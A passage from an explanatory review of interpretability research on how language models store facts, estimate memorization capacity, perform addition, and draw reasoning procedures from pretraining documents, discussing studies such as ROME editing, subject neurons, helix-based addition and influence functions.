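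Their account divides recall into three steps. First, at "France", the early MLPs add information about many things associated with the country. By the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens that the subject's vector most strongly suggested appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Iron Man, these tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Switching off ten early MLP layers reduced the share of such tokens by about 88%, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

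Next, the relation "capital of" reaches the position at "is". Attention in the upper layers then uses that relation to pick out "Paris" from the information the model has added at "France". For 68.2% of the prompts, the output of at least one attention layer in GPT-2 already pointed to the token the model would produce. That token ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention does more than copy an answer that was already prominent there.

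In this account, attention layers play a larger part in storing facts than Meng and colleagues suggested. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2, the weights of a single attention head mapped the subject to the answer. MLP layers also produced the answer at the last position for 31.3% of the prompts. These figures are approximate because Geva and colleagues used the model's final output step to translate intermediate vectors into words, a method that is less reliable in early layers.

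### Where a fact seems to be and where an edit can change it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the layer where causal tracing locates a fact is the best place to change it, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of them in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that editing methods usually target. The editing method ROME still worked at almost every layer tested. Its average score for installing a false answer was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last.

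Tracing did not help predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Edits succeeded so often that tracing had little variation to explain, but that high success rate itself undermines ROME as a test of where a fact is stored. Since each layer adds to the same vector, an edit in one layer can presumably outweigh a fact that comes from another.

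Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) later studied how a model recognizes the subject of a fact. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, they gave Qwen2.5-7B varied prompts about 200 well-known people and places, and found the MLP neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to each subject. For 99% of the subjects, this neuron was in the first six of 28 layers. The same neuron usually ranked first when they misspelled "Barack Obama", and results were similarly stable for acronyms and for names in other languages.

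They then multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3. On a scale where 1 is normal recall and 0 is the level for an unfamiliar name, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.12, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly selective effect. However, a negative multiplier reverses the neuron's usual output instead of just removing it, so switching the neuron off might reduce recall less.

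Yona and colleagues also replaced the name in a question with "X", gave it an average vector for many subjects, and activated one subject's neuron. On questions that the model could already answer with the name, the right answer was among the five most likely tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another subject's neuron. The effects were weaker in the six other models they studied, and they chose the strength of activation separately for each subject, which may have inflated the result. These neurons identify a subject but do not by themselves specify facts about it, such as its capital or spouse. Disabling one could therefore make many facts unavailable while leaving intact the weights that supply them.

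### When training text becomes a usable fact

A model can recall a fact from a subject's name only if training has linked the fact to the name. To study when this happens, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a biography with a date and city of birth, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of work. They chose nearly all of these details at random, so a model could learn them only from the biographies. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked the models about the other half.

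When each person had only one biography, with its six sentences in a fixed order, the models memorized the text but answered almost none of the questions about the second half of the people. Larger models, longer training and different fine-tuning settings did not fix this. The models did much better when Allen-Zhu and Li wrote several versions of each biography, shuffled its sentences or replaced "she" with the person's full name before the main training.

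To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's vectors at different positions. When the model had trained on varied biographies of each person, the classifiers could read nearly all the facts at the person's name. When it had trained on only one biography per person, the information was spread over other words in the text. This is probably because the employer in a fixed biography always follows the same birthplace, university and field of study, so the model can learn to predict the employer from that combination. A question, however, supplies only the name. When the order of the sentences varies in training, the name is the most dependable clue, so the model learns to link the facts to it.

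A model can also learn to use a fact that it has seen in only one wording. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the main training, a model with one biography per person correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. It first learned facts from the questions and then connected them with the biographies, which apparently taught it to attach facts to names more generally. Adding varied biographies of some people, called "celebrities" in the study, also improved the answers about people with only one biography. The models seem to use some of the same procedure to store and retrieve facts about different people.

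Removing a "fact" by damaging this shared procedure would therefore impair recall of other facts too. The experiments also show why we can't determine what a model has learned just by counting the copies of a text in its training data. A few differently worded versions of a biography could improve recall more than a hundred identical copies, which could favour recitation.

### How many facts fit in a model

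Random biographies also let researchers measure how much a model stores, because the amount of information in them is known. One bit distinguishes two equally likely possibilities, so a choice among $n$ takes $\log_2 n$ bits. Allen-Zhu and Li allowed 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 dates of birth, so each date takes about 16 bits. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which uses the same kind of test, puts the total at about 47.6 bits per person, excluding the name.

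A later paper in Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* series (2024) used this approach to estimate that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with a billion weights could hold about 42 million such biographies.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, obtained about 3.6 bits per weight using strings of random tokens. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. For $N$ strings of $S$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, the information a model has stored is:

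$$\text{mem} = N S \log_2 V - \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(-\log_2 p(s_j)\right)$$

The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the strings using the trained model, where $p(s_j)$ is the probability the model gives to string $j$. The saving ranges from no bits, for a model that has learned nothing, to all of them, for a model that predicts every token with certainty. As Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off, and they took that plateau as the model's capacity.

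The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. With random strings, the model only has to predict each string in its original order, since there are no facts to reword, and every token it learns counts. The biography measure counts the facts about each person, but to use those facts the model must also learn sentence patterns and connect each fact with the right name across different wordings.

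The amount of repetition also differs. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) points out that the 2-bit figure requires about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and that 100 exposures give only 1 bit. Morris and colleagues trained on 2,048 strings at a time for a million steps. A dataset just large enough to fill the capacity of their 6.9-million-weight model would contain about 36,000 strings, so the model would see each one more than 50,000 times. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from repetition and how much from the type of content. Neither figure is a firm upper limit, because better training might let a model store more.

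The number of bits used to store each weight does not set the limit either. When Morris and colleagues doubled it from 16 to 32, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain how an MLP can store facts so efficiently by constructing one from a formula instead of training it. The number of facts it holds grows with its size at the best possible rate. They could also change the facts a small transformer recalled by replacing one MLP with another. An MLP can therefore serve as a removable store, though a model trained on ordinary text need not be organized that way.

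The estimates explain why a model cannot memorize most of its training text. Morris and colleagues describe a model with eight billion weights and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, its capacity is 3.6 gigabytes, roughly 2,000 times smaller than the text. Their smaller models, trained on real text without duplicates, memorized individual passages until they neared capacity. With more data, they relied increasingly on patterns shared between passages. Those trained on the largest datasets completed training passages hardly more often than unseen ones.

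Facts take much less room than the sentences that state them. At a perplexity of 19, about that of OLMo-2 7B on general text, a token carries $\log_2 19 \approx 4.2$ bits that the model could not predict. Memorizing an ordinary 48-token passage would therefore take about 200 bits, enough to store more than four of the invented biographies. Even so, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights to learn everything in Wikidata, a large public database of facts, in 100 passes. Longer training might lower that number, because in the work behind the estimate the fraction of facts recalled was still rising at 1,000 passes.

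### Common and rare facts

With limited room, a model is likely to favour facts that help it predict many texts. The average drop in accuracy on closed-book questions after the curvature edit hides large differences between common and rare facts. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 relations. Accuracy changed by only a few percentage points on common ones, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer. On the relation between a company and its chief executive, which they place among the least frequent, accuracy fell by 78% relative to the original model.

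This fits the curvature account. If many texts mention a fact, the model uses the weights that store it on many texts, so those weights should have high average curvature and survive the edit. However, the ordering by frequency is only approximate. Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. It ranks relations by how readily that model had learned a simple linear structure for them, which tends to correlate with frequency. Relations also differ in other ways. A question about a chief executive has far more possible answers than one about a country's largest city, and the right answer can change during the period the training data cover.

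Other evidence that frequency matters is strong. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reviews work showing that accuracy rises with the number of training documents that mention an entity, and proposes a formula that combines this effect with model size. It also describes how a common fact can suppress a related rare one. But *LMEnt* (2025), which counts mentions of entities instead of matching strings, found that frequency alone did not determine which facts a model learned or forgot, and that the stage of training at which a fact first appeared may also matter.

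A model can answer a question about a rare fact wrongly even when it has stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that are missing from the weights from facts that a model holds but fails to retrieve. Storage rates for the most and least popular fifths of its facts differed by only about five percentage points, but rates of direct recall among stored facts differed far more. The steep fall in accuracy on chief executives could therefore mean that the edit made stored facts harder to retrieve, not that it erased them. Accuracy on one form of question cannot distinguish between these explanations.

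### Why larger models keep rare material

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain how common material can crowd out rare material during training. They begin with a simple network that learns a mixture of tasks. Each task has several features, and the value of learning feature $j$ of task $k$ is:

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the frequency of the task and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much the feature reduces the loss on it. A network with room for $N$ features does best by keeping the $N$ most valuable. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and each task's features reduce its loss by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the first feature of the rare task is worth 0.05. A network with room for four features learns nothing about the rare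 task. With room for five, it also learns the rare task's first feature, because the common task's fifth is worth 0.04.

This limit remains however long the small network trains, even though it could learn the rare task if trained on that alone. To observe how the tasks compete, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps, then supplied all the missed examples at once. Small networks learned some of the rare task from each batch, but training on the common tasks erased it before the next one. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks well enough that those tasks produced only weak updates, so these networks kept part of what they had learned about the rare task and built on it with the next batch.

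They then trained OLMo models with four million to four billion weights on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks. One task was to compare tokens by a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Each task appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they also succeeded on examples withheld from training. When the total number of examples was fixed, longer gaps between them made learning worse.

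For the comparison task, Huang and colleagues measured how closely updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that mattered for the task. The cosine similarity averaged 0.10 but varied widely in the model with 20 million weights, and was close to zero in the model with a billion. This agrees with Eichin and colleagues' finding that other training data overwrote recited passages less in larger models. Huang and colleagues' result is better evidence about rare material because they chose the tasks in advance, whereas Eichin and colleagues studied passages that had survived to the end of training.

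The artificial tasks, however, follow rules. A model that sees part of an addition table can infer the rest, but it must learn each person's birthplace separately. The same competition for weights should apply to facts, though these experiments do not measure how many mentions a fact needs. They do suggest that retaining individual examples can help a model learn a general rule, since it needs to keep something from one rare example until it sees the next.

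### The same fact in different formats

So far, we have assumed that a model stores one connection between France and Paris that it can use for any question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested this assumption in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, using 230 facts, including capitals, official languages and company headquarters. They asked about each fact in six formats: completing a sentence, filling a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right answer from a list, choosing a wrong one, and judging whether a statement was true.

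They followed OLMo-3 7B through 105 saved versions from different stages of training. If the model has a single store, a fact that it can retrieve in one format should be available in any other format it has learned to handle. Let $E(f,t)$ be the first version that reliably retrieves fact $f$ in format $t$. The prediction is:

$$E(f,t) \le \max\left(E(f,\bar{t}),\, E(\cdot,t)\right)$$

The first term on the right is when the fact first appears in any other format. The second is when the model becomes competent at format $t$, meaning it reliably retrieves at least a quarter of the facts in that format. For example, if the model can name the capital of France in an open question by version 30 and is competent at multiple choice by version 40, it should be able to choose Paris from a list by version 40.

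This prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that Elhelo and colleagues could test. In a larger model, with 32 billion weights, it failed for 50.3%. Changing the threshold for reliable retrieval made little difference to the failure rate in the smaller model, but a stricter threshold lowered it to 33.5% in the larger one.

Some failures may occur because some formats are harder than others. A weak association could be enough to choose Paris from four options but not to produce it unaided. Consistent with this, facts that the model already knew in a multiple-choice or true-or-false format transferred poorly. Excluding the true-or-false test, only 3–42% of them appeared on time in another format, compared with 40–90% of facts the model could already write out. But even facts it could write out often failed to appear in other formats, so difficulty does not explain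 every failure.

Elhelo and colleagues then looked for separate components in fully trained OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models. For each fact and format, they trained a mask to select a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons. Switching these off had to remove the answer in that format while preserving other facts and the same fact in other formats. For official languages in OLMo-2 7B, accuracy in the target format fell by 29–89%, and no other average fell by more than 8%. They measured these effects on wordings not used to train the masks.

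Elhelo and colleagues also replaced the country's name with "xx" and copied in the selected components' activations from a normal run. The model recovered 69–102% of the accuracy it had lost. They conclude that models store the same fact separately for different formats.

The results also allow a weaker conclusion, that several formats could draw on one stored association but use different components to turn it into an answer. Disabling the components for multiple choice would then affect only that format. Copying their activations from a normal run could also restore the answer, because those activations may already contain information retrieved elsewhere. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to show that the components themselves supply the fact before any shared lookup happens. Under either explanation, a search that uses only one format can miss components that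 matter in another.

Written reasoning appears to combine these routes. On questions about which country a landmark is in, disabling the components for one format lowered Gemma-2 9B's accuracy by 20–72% when it answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned step by step first. Disabling the components for a different format lowered accuracy by 11–31% with reasoning and by at most 8% without it. A model can therefore fail to give a fact directly but still reach it by writing out related information first.

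The curvature edit may therefore have damaged the last stages of producing an answer and left much of the underlying association in place. It changed layers 23 to 25 of 32, well above the early layers where Geva and colleagues found that MLPs add most information about a subject, although depths in different models are only roughly comparable. The edit also harmed written trivia answers far more than most multiple-choice answers, as we would expect if the two formats use partly separate components. Testing the same facts in both formats, with and without written reasoning, would show whether the edit removed the chief executives' names or only one way of recalling them. Unlearning a fact requires the same tests, because a model that no longer gives the fact in one format may still give it in another.

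## Whether models remember or compute arithmetic

After the curvature edit, OLMo-2 kept only about two-thirds to three-quarters of its accuracy in mathematics, while most of its logic scores barely changed. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized individual sums, or that it may compute them with precise mechanisms it rarely uses for other text. Research on how models add two numbers helps evaluate these explanations, although most of it concerns other models.

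### Three ways to add

A model could answer "36 + 59 =" by looking it up in a stored table, with a separate entry for each pair of numbers. It could instead combine many partial rules, or heuristics, such as one for sums that end in 5 and another for sums between 90 and 119. Or it could follow a general algorithm that works for any two numbers it can represent. These accounts make different predictions:

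| | Sums absent from training | Typical errors | Damage to a few weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table | Fails | Mostly on rare sums | Removes some sums and leaves the rest |
| Partial rules | Succeeds where enough rules apply | Right in some respects, such as the last digit | Weakens the sums that fit the damaged rules |
| General algorithm | Succeeds throughout its range | Reflect a faulty step | Affects all sums that use the damaged step |

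Even a table that went well beyond two-digit numbers would need only a small share of a model's weights. The numbers from 0 to 300 form 90,601 ordered pairs, and each answer takes about 9.2 bits. At Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per weight, all the answers would fit in about 420,000 weights, a tiny part of a model with seven billion.

### From a table to an algorithm

A small network can switch methods during training. The standard example is modular addition, which wraps around at a fixed number called the modulus. With a modulus of 12, 8 + 6 = 2. Researchers train the network on some of the possible sums and test it on the rest. It soon gets every training sum right but fails on the others, as we would expect if it had memorized a table. After much more training, it begins to answer the withheld sums correctly.

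This delayed change is called grokking. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how the network replaces its memorized examples with a compact circuit that represents numbers as positions on several circles. The network is equally accurate on the training sums before and after the change, so testing it on those sums cannot reveal which method it is using.

### Many partial rules

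Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the mechanism behind arithmetic in four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They used problems such as "226 – 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and single-token answers. To find the important components, they used a variant of causal tracing that replaces one component's activation at a time with its activation from a different problem.

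Nikankin and colleagues found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. MLP layers from layer 16 onwards then build up the answer there, and about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, account for most of this computation. Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One responds to subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, or when the middle digit of the answer is 6. They wrote a program to compare each neuron's strongest responses with a list of such patterns, and 91% of the important neurons matched at least one.

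A simplified example shows how rules like these could solve 36 + 59. Suppose four rules apply, and each gives one point to every answer that fits it:

| Rule | 85 | 94 | 95 | 97 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 70 and 99 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Between 90 and 119 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Odd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ends in 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The right answer, 95, wins although no single rule picks it out. Without the last rule, it would tie with 97.

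Switching off neurons in Llama 3 8B also had only a partial effect. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still solved some problems that fit the rule because other rules supported the right answer, or because the switched-off neurons had never responded to those problems. The problems the intact model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so a shortage of rules did not explain its mistakes. But the matching neurons for the problems it got wrong gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

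These results are good evidence against a pure table, because a table entry should respond to one addition problem and these neurons respond to hundreds. They are weaker evidence against an algorithm, because a neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 must already have received a combination of both last digits, and combining them is part of addition. Nikankin and colleagues also drew up the list of patterns by inspecting neurons, and they acknowledge that human preconceptions may have shaped it.

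"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" found no sign of a sudden switch like grokking in versions of Pythia 6.9B saved during training. The rules developed gradually, and at every stage examined, switching off the neurons that matched a problem greatly reduced accuracy. However, the earliest version examined came from step 23,000 of 143,000, when the model first became good at arithmetic, so it could have relied on a small table of memorized answers before that.

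### Numbers on circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe something closer to an algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they could approximate a model's vector for a number $a$ by combining nine terms, namely $a$ itself and a cosine and a sine for each of four periods $T$:

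$$a, \quad \cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, and the position repeats every $T$ numbers. The circle with period 10 therefore records the last digit, and the circle with period 2 records whether the number is odd or even. Adding the linear term $a$ turns the circles into a kind of helix.

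Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this structure by giving it a sum with a first number other than $a$, then replacing that number's vector with one built from the nine terms for $a$. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the right answer for $a + b$ by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the model's own vector for $a$ and 3.1 for an approximation using nine powers of $a$.

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles on each circle. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. The angles add up to 540, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. The other circles work in the same way:

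| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The circle with period 100 already identifies 95, but 94 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees away from it. The smaller circles separate such neighbours much more clearly. A simple way to combine the four is to score each possible answer $c$ by how well it matches the sum on every circle:

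$$S(c) = \sum_T \cos\left(\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{T}\right)$$

For 36 + 59, this gives 95 a score of 4 and its neighbours 94 and 96 a score of about 1.1. The answers 85 and 105 score about 3.8, because they differ from 95 only on the largest circle. 95 and 195 fall at the same point on every circle, so the model needs something else, such as the straight-line term, to determine the hundreds digit.

A straight line alone would not be accurate enough to explain how well GPT-J adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line closely to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers from 0 to 99, and added numbers by their positions along it. For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

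In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9–14 carry most of the information about the two numbers to the final position. MLPs in layers 14–18 produce the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks that learned modular addition. They suspect that the MLPs use identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$, but could not isolate this step. The helix for the sum explained less of Llama's behaviour than of the other models', so Llama may also use other methods.

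### A shared addition module in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B more closely, using questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of an activation from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model usually gave the number they expected. Sometimes it gave that number plus 100, such as 114 instead of 14, as we would expect if the circles do not determine the hundreds digit. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (May 2026) describes the same work in plain language.

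Feucht and colleagues traced much of the calculation to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. The neurons fall into groups, one for each period, and each group produces the sum's position on one circle. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Setting these two to zero made the model more likely to give an answer that was off by one, which has the wrong parity. Setting all 28 to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. When the researchers instead set all the other neurons in that MLP to zero, accuracy was still 86%.

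Llama's use of the same neurons for months and numbers does not by itself rule out a table, since the model could turn August into 8 and then look up 8 + 6. The division of the neurons by period is much harder to explain with a table. However, Feucht and colleagues could change Llama's answers by moving the sum around the circles only when they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. They also studied only one model and did not work out how it converts 14 into February.

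### How far the two accounts disagree

A neuron can fit both descriptions. One that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a digit rule in Nikankin and colleagues' scheme, but could equally be part of the circle with period 10. The disagreement is about whether such neurons form a coordinated system that covers every sum. Feucht and colleagues' groups suggest some coordination, but Nikankin and colleagues also found neurons that respond to a single range of answers, which fit the circles less well. A model may well use both methods, a possibility that *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) raises for the related task of comparing measurements.

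The pattern of GPT-J's errors is consistent with both memory and computation. When the model gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that the model was failing to carry, but answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. They now think the model errs when converting the helix into an answer. Errors of 10 fit the circles well, since 85 and 105 come closest to 95 in the calculation above. They also fit partial rules that get the last digit right but the range wrong. A memorized table could produce them too, if the model confused the entry for 36 + 59 with the one for 36 + 49.

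Sums with many digits are a better test of whether a model relies on a memorized table, because there are about $8 \times 10^{19}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many to store. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that accuracy collapsed on sums with more digits, even after the model's internal representation of last digits had improved. The paper concludes that training can give a model useful number circles without giving it a rule that extends to longer numbers. But it notes that such a test combines two difficulties, representing a longer number and applying the procedure to it. A model could therefore fail even if it has a general algorithm for short numbers.

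Gemini Pro may also add numbers of different lengths in different ways when the prompt doesn't prescribe a method. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes a formula for how accuracy should fall with length if a model always uses the same method. The formula fitted Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro. When the prompt prescribed a digit-by-digit method, the formula fitted all three.

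### What the edit does to OLMo-2's arithmetic

Merullo and colleagues give an example of the edited OLMo-2 failing a GSM8K word problem. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before and after the edit, the model calculates that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse 160, and writes "20 + 80 + 160". The original model then gives the total as 260, but the edited one gives 220. The rest of the working is identical, so the edited model set up the problem correctly and got both multiplications right.

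Goodfire cites this and similar examples as evidence that the edited model's loss of accuracy in mathematics comes largely from arithmetic errors. However, Merullo and colleagues say that other answers changed more, and they do not count how many failures were arithmetic errors. One could test Goodfire's explanation by having a calculator fill in each result while the edited model writes its working. If the explanation is right, most of the lost accuracy on GSM8K should return.

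The MMLU-Pro scores show a similar but less clear pattern. After the edit, accuracy in mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while computer science barely changed, going from 26.1% to 26.3%. Accuracy also fell in other subjects that often require calculation, by 5.7 percentage points in business, 4.2 in chemistry and 3.7 in physics. But it fell by 4.4 points in health, which presumably involves less calculation, perhaps because health depends on specialized facts. Engineering fell by only 0.8 points, but the original model scored just 15.4% there, so accuracy had little room to fall.

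### Why both explanations fit

Low average curvature can mark either a memorized item or a procedure used for few texts, so the edit could remove a stored answer to 36 + 59 or part of an exact algorithm for addition. The size of the performance loss is not evidence for stored answers over an algorithm either, because an algorithm can depend on very few neurons, such as the 28 in Llama, and removing them can do great damage.

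If OLMo-2 resembles GPT-J or Llama, it may already have computed the sum before layer 23, where the edit begins. As with facts, the edit may have damaged only the last stage, which converts the sum into an answer. Llama can fail in this way without any edit. It often gives wrong answers to questions such as "twenty months after October". When Feucht and colleagues copied Llama's activations from such failures into an addition problem, the activations still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of tests. Researchers could test OLMo-2 by training a classifier to predict the sum from its layer 22 activations.

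### Telling stored sums from a rare algorithm

The participation ratio, which Bernstein and colleagues used to measure how widely a network uses a direction, could help separate the explanations. Researchers could calculate it for the directions that the edit removes, using only the 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers instead of ordinary text. A direction that stores one answer would score about 0.0001, a rule for sums that end in 5 would score about 0.1, and a step that every sum uses equally would score 1. Researchers could then remove the low-ratio and high-ratio directions separately to see which the model needs. This test would identify a table fairly clearly, but it might not distinguish partial rules from an algorithm, because a neuron that belongs to a circle also responds to only some sums.

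A more direct experiment would withhold some sums from training, as the grokking experiments do. Researchers would have to remove each chosen sum in every form, including words and reversed order, and train a model on the remaining text. If the model failed on the withheld sums even before the edit, it was relying on memorized answers. If it succeeded, they could apply the edit and compare the withheld sums with similarly difficult sums that had stayed in the data. If accuracy fell equally on both sets, the edit had damaged a method the model uses for both. If accuracy fell more on the sums the model had seen, the model can compute answers but had also stored some of them.

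## What reasoning draws from the training data

OLMo-2 largely kept its logical reasoning ability after the curvature edit, and some models add numbers with methods that work for many sums. Reasoning means deriving an answer through intermediate steps, and neither result shows what a model learned from its training text that lets it do this.

In a word problem adapted from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A model that answers correctly could have stored the whole solution from a page that contained this problem. It could have stored a template, $a + b + 2a$, and filled in the numbers. Or it could have learned a general procedure for turning statements about quantities into calculations.

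The stored solution, the template and the general procedure all give 190. If we change the numbers, the stored solution fails but the template still works. If we also add a condition, only the general procedure still works. The stored solution needs a training document with the answer, the template needs similar problems, and the general procedure could draw on many kinds of text.

### Tracing answers to training documents

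In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the training documents that most affected a model's answers. Retraining the model without each document would take far too much compute, so they used influence functions, which estimate the effect of a small change in the training data.

Suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, and its average training loss is $\frac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. The loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$. If we give one document a little extra importance, $\epsilon$, and the loss on that document has gradient $g$, the lowest point moves to about $-\epsilon g/h$. The document therefore has more effect where the curvature is low, because other text does less to hold the weight in place. With many weights, the influence of document $x$ on an answer is:

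$$I(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(x, \theta)$$

Here $f$ is the log-probability of the answer, $L$ is the loss on the document, and $H$ is the curvature matrix. A high score means training on the document makes the answer more likely. Ruis and colleagues approximated $H$ with a refinement of K-FAC and considered only the MLP weights. To check the method, they removed the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

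Ruis and colleagues studied two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and calculated the slope of a line through two points. The larger model calculated slopes and solved simple equations. For each answer, including its written steps, they ranked five million training documents by their influence on it.

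For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. (The paper describes two such mathematical cases, which would be 5% of 40 questions rather than 7.4%.) For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains the fall from 55% to 30%.

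The low figures for mathematics are evidence against retrieval only if the five million documents contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of the collection. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, they found answers to individual steps in documents that had not ranked in the top 500. For slopes and equations, they found only three such answers. The evidence against retrieval is therefore fairly good for the sums but weak for the other tasks, which were the only ones the larger model did.

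Ruis and colleagues have stronger evidence for shared procedures. If a model solves every slope problem in the same way, the same documents should help with all of them. To test this, they correlated the influence scores of all five million documents between pairs of questions. The scores were positively correlated for questions from the same mathematical task in three of the four combinations of task and model, but not for most pairs of factual questions. Control questions with similar wording but no reasoning mostly showed no correlation either, although the format of the written steps explained some of the correlation between mathematical questions.

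The documents fit this explanation. For 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions, and all 20 of the larger model's, the top 100 documents included a method for calculating a slope. One was a JavaScript function that computes $(y_2 - y_1)/(x_2 - x_1)$. A document like this can help with every slope question without containing any of the answers.

Such a procedure is still narrow. Questions from different mathematical tasks generally showed no correlation, so the results do not show a single reasoning ability behind all of them. Computer code was influential for every task, which may point to something broader. In a related experiment, *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that first training models on abstract data generated by algorithms improves later training on language, code and mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*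 (2025) found that different types of such data improve different skills, as the narrow correlations would suggest.

The five million documents were only a sample of the training data. The models might have depended on rare documents outside the sample, though Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple mathematics. The researchers also ignored the fine-tuning data, which may have taught the models how to set out their steps. Each document contributed less to a mathematical answer than to a factual one, relative to the amount of information in the answer. But in the larger model, the top documents unexpectedly held a slightly larger share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts.

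### How performance follows word counts

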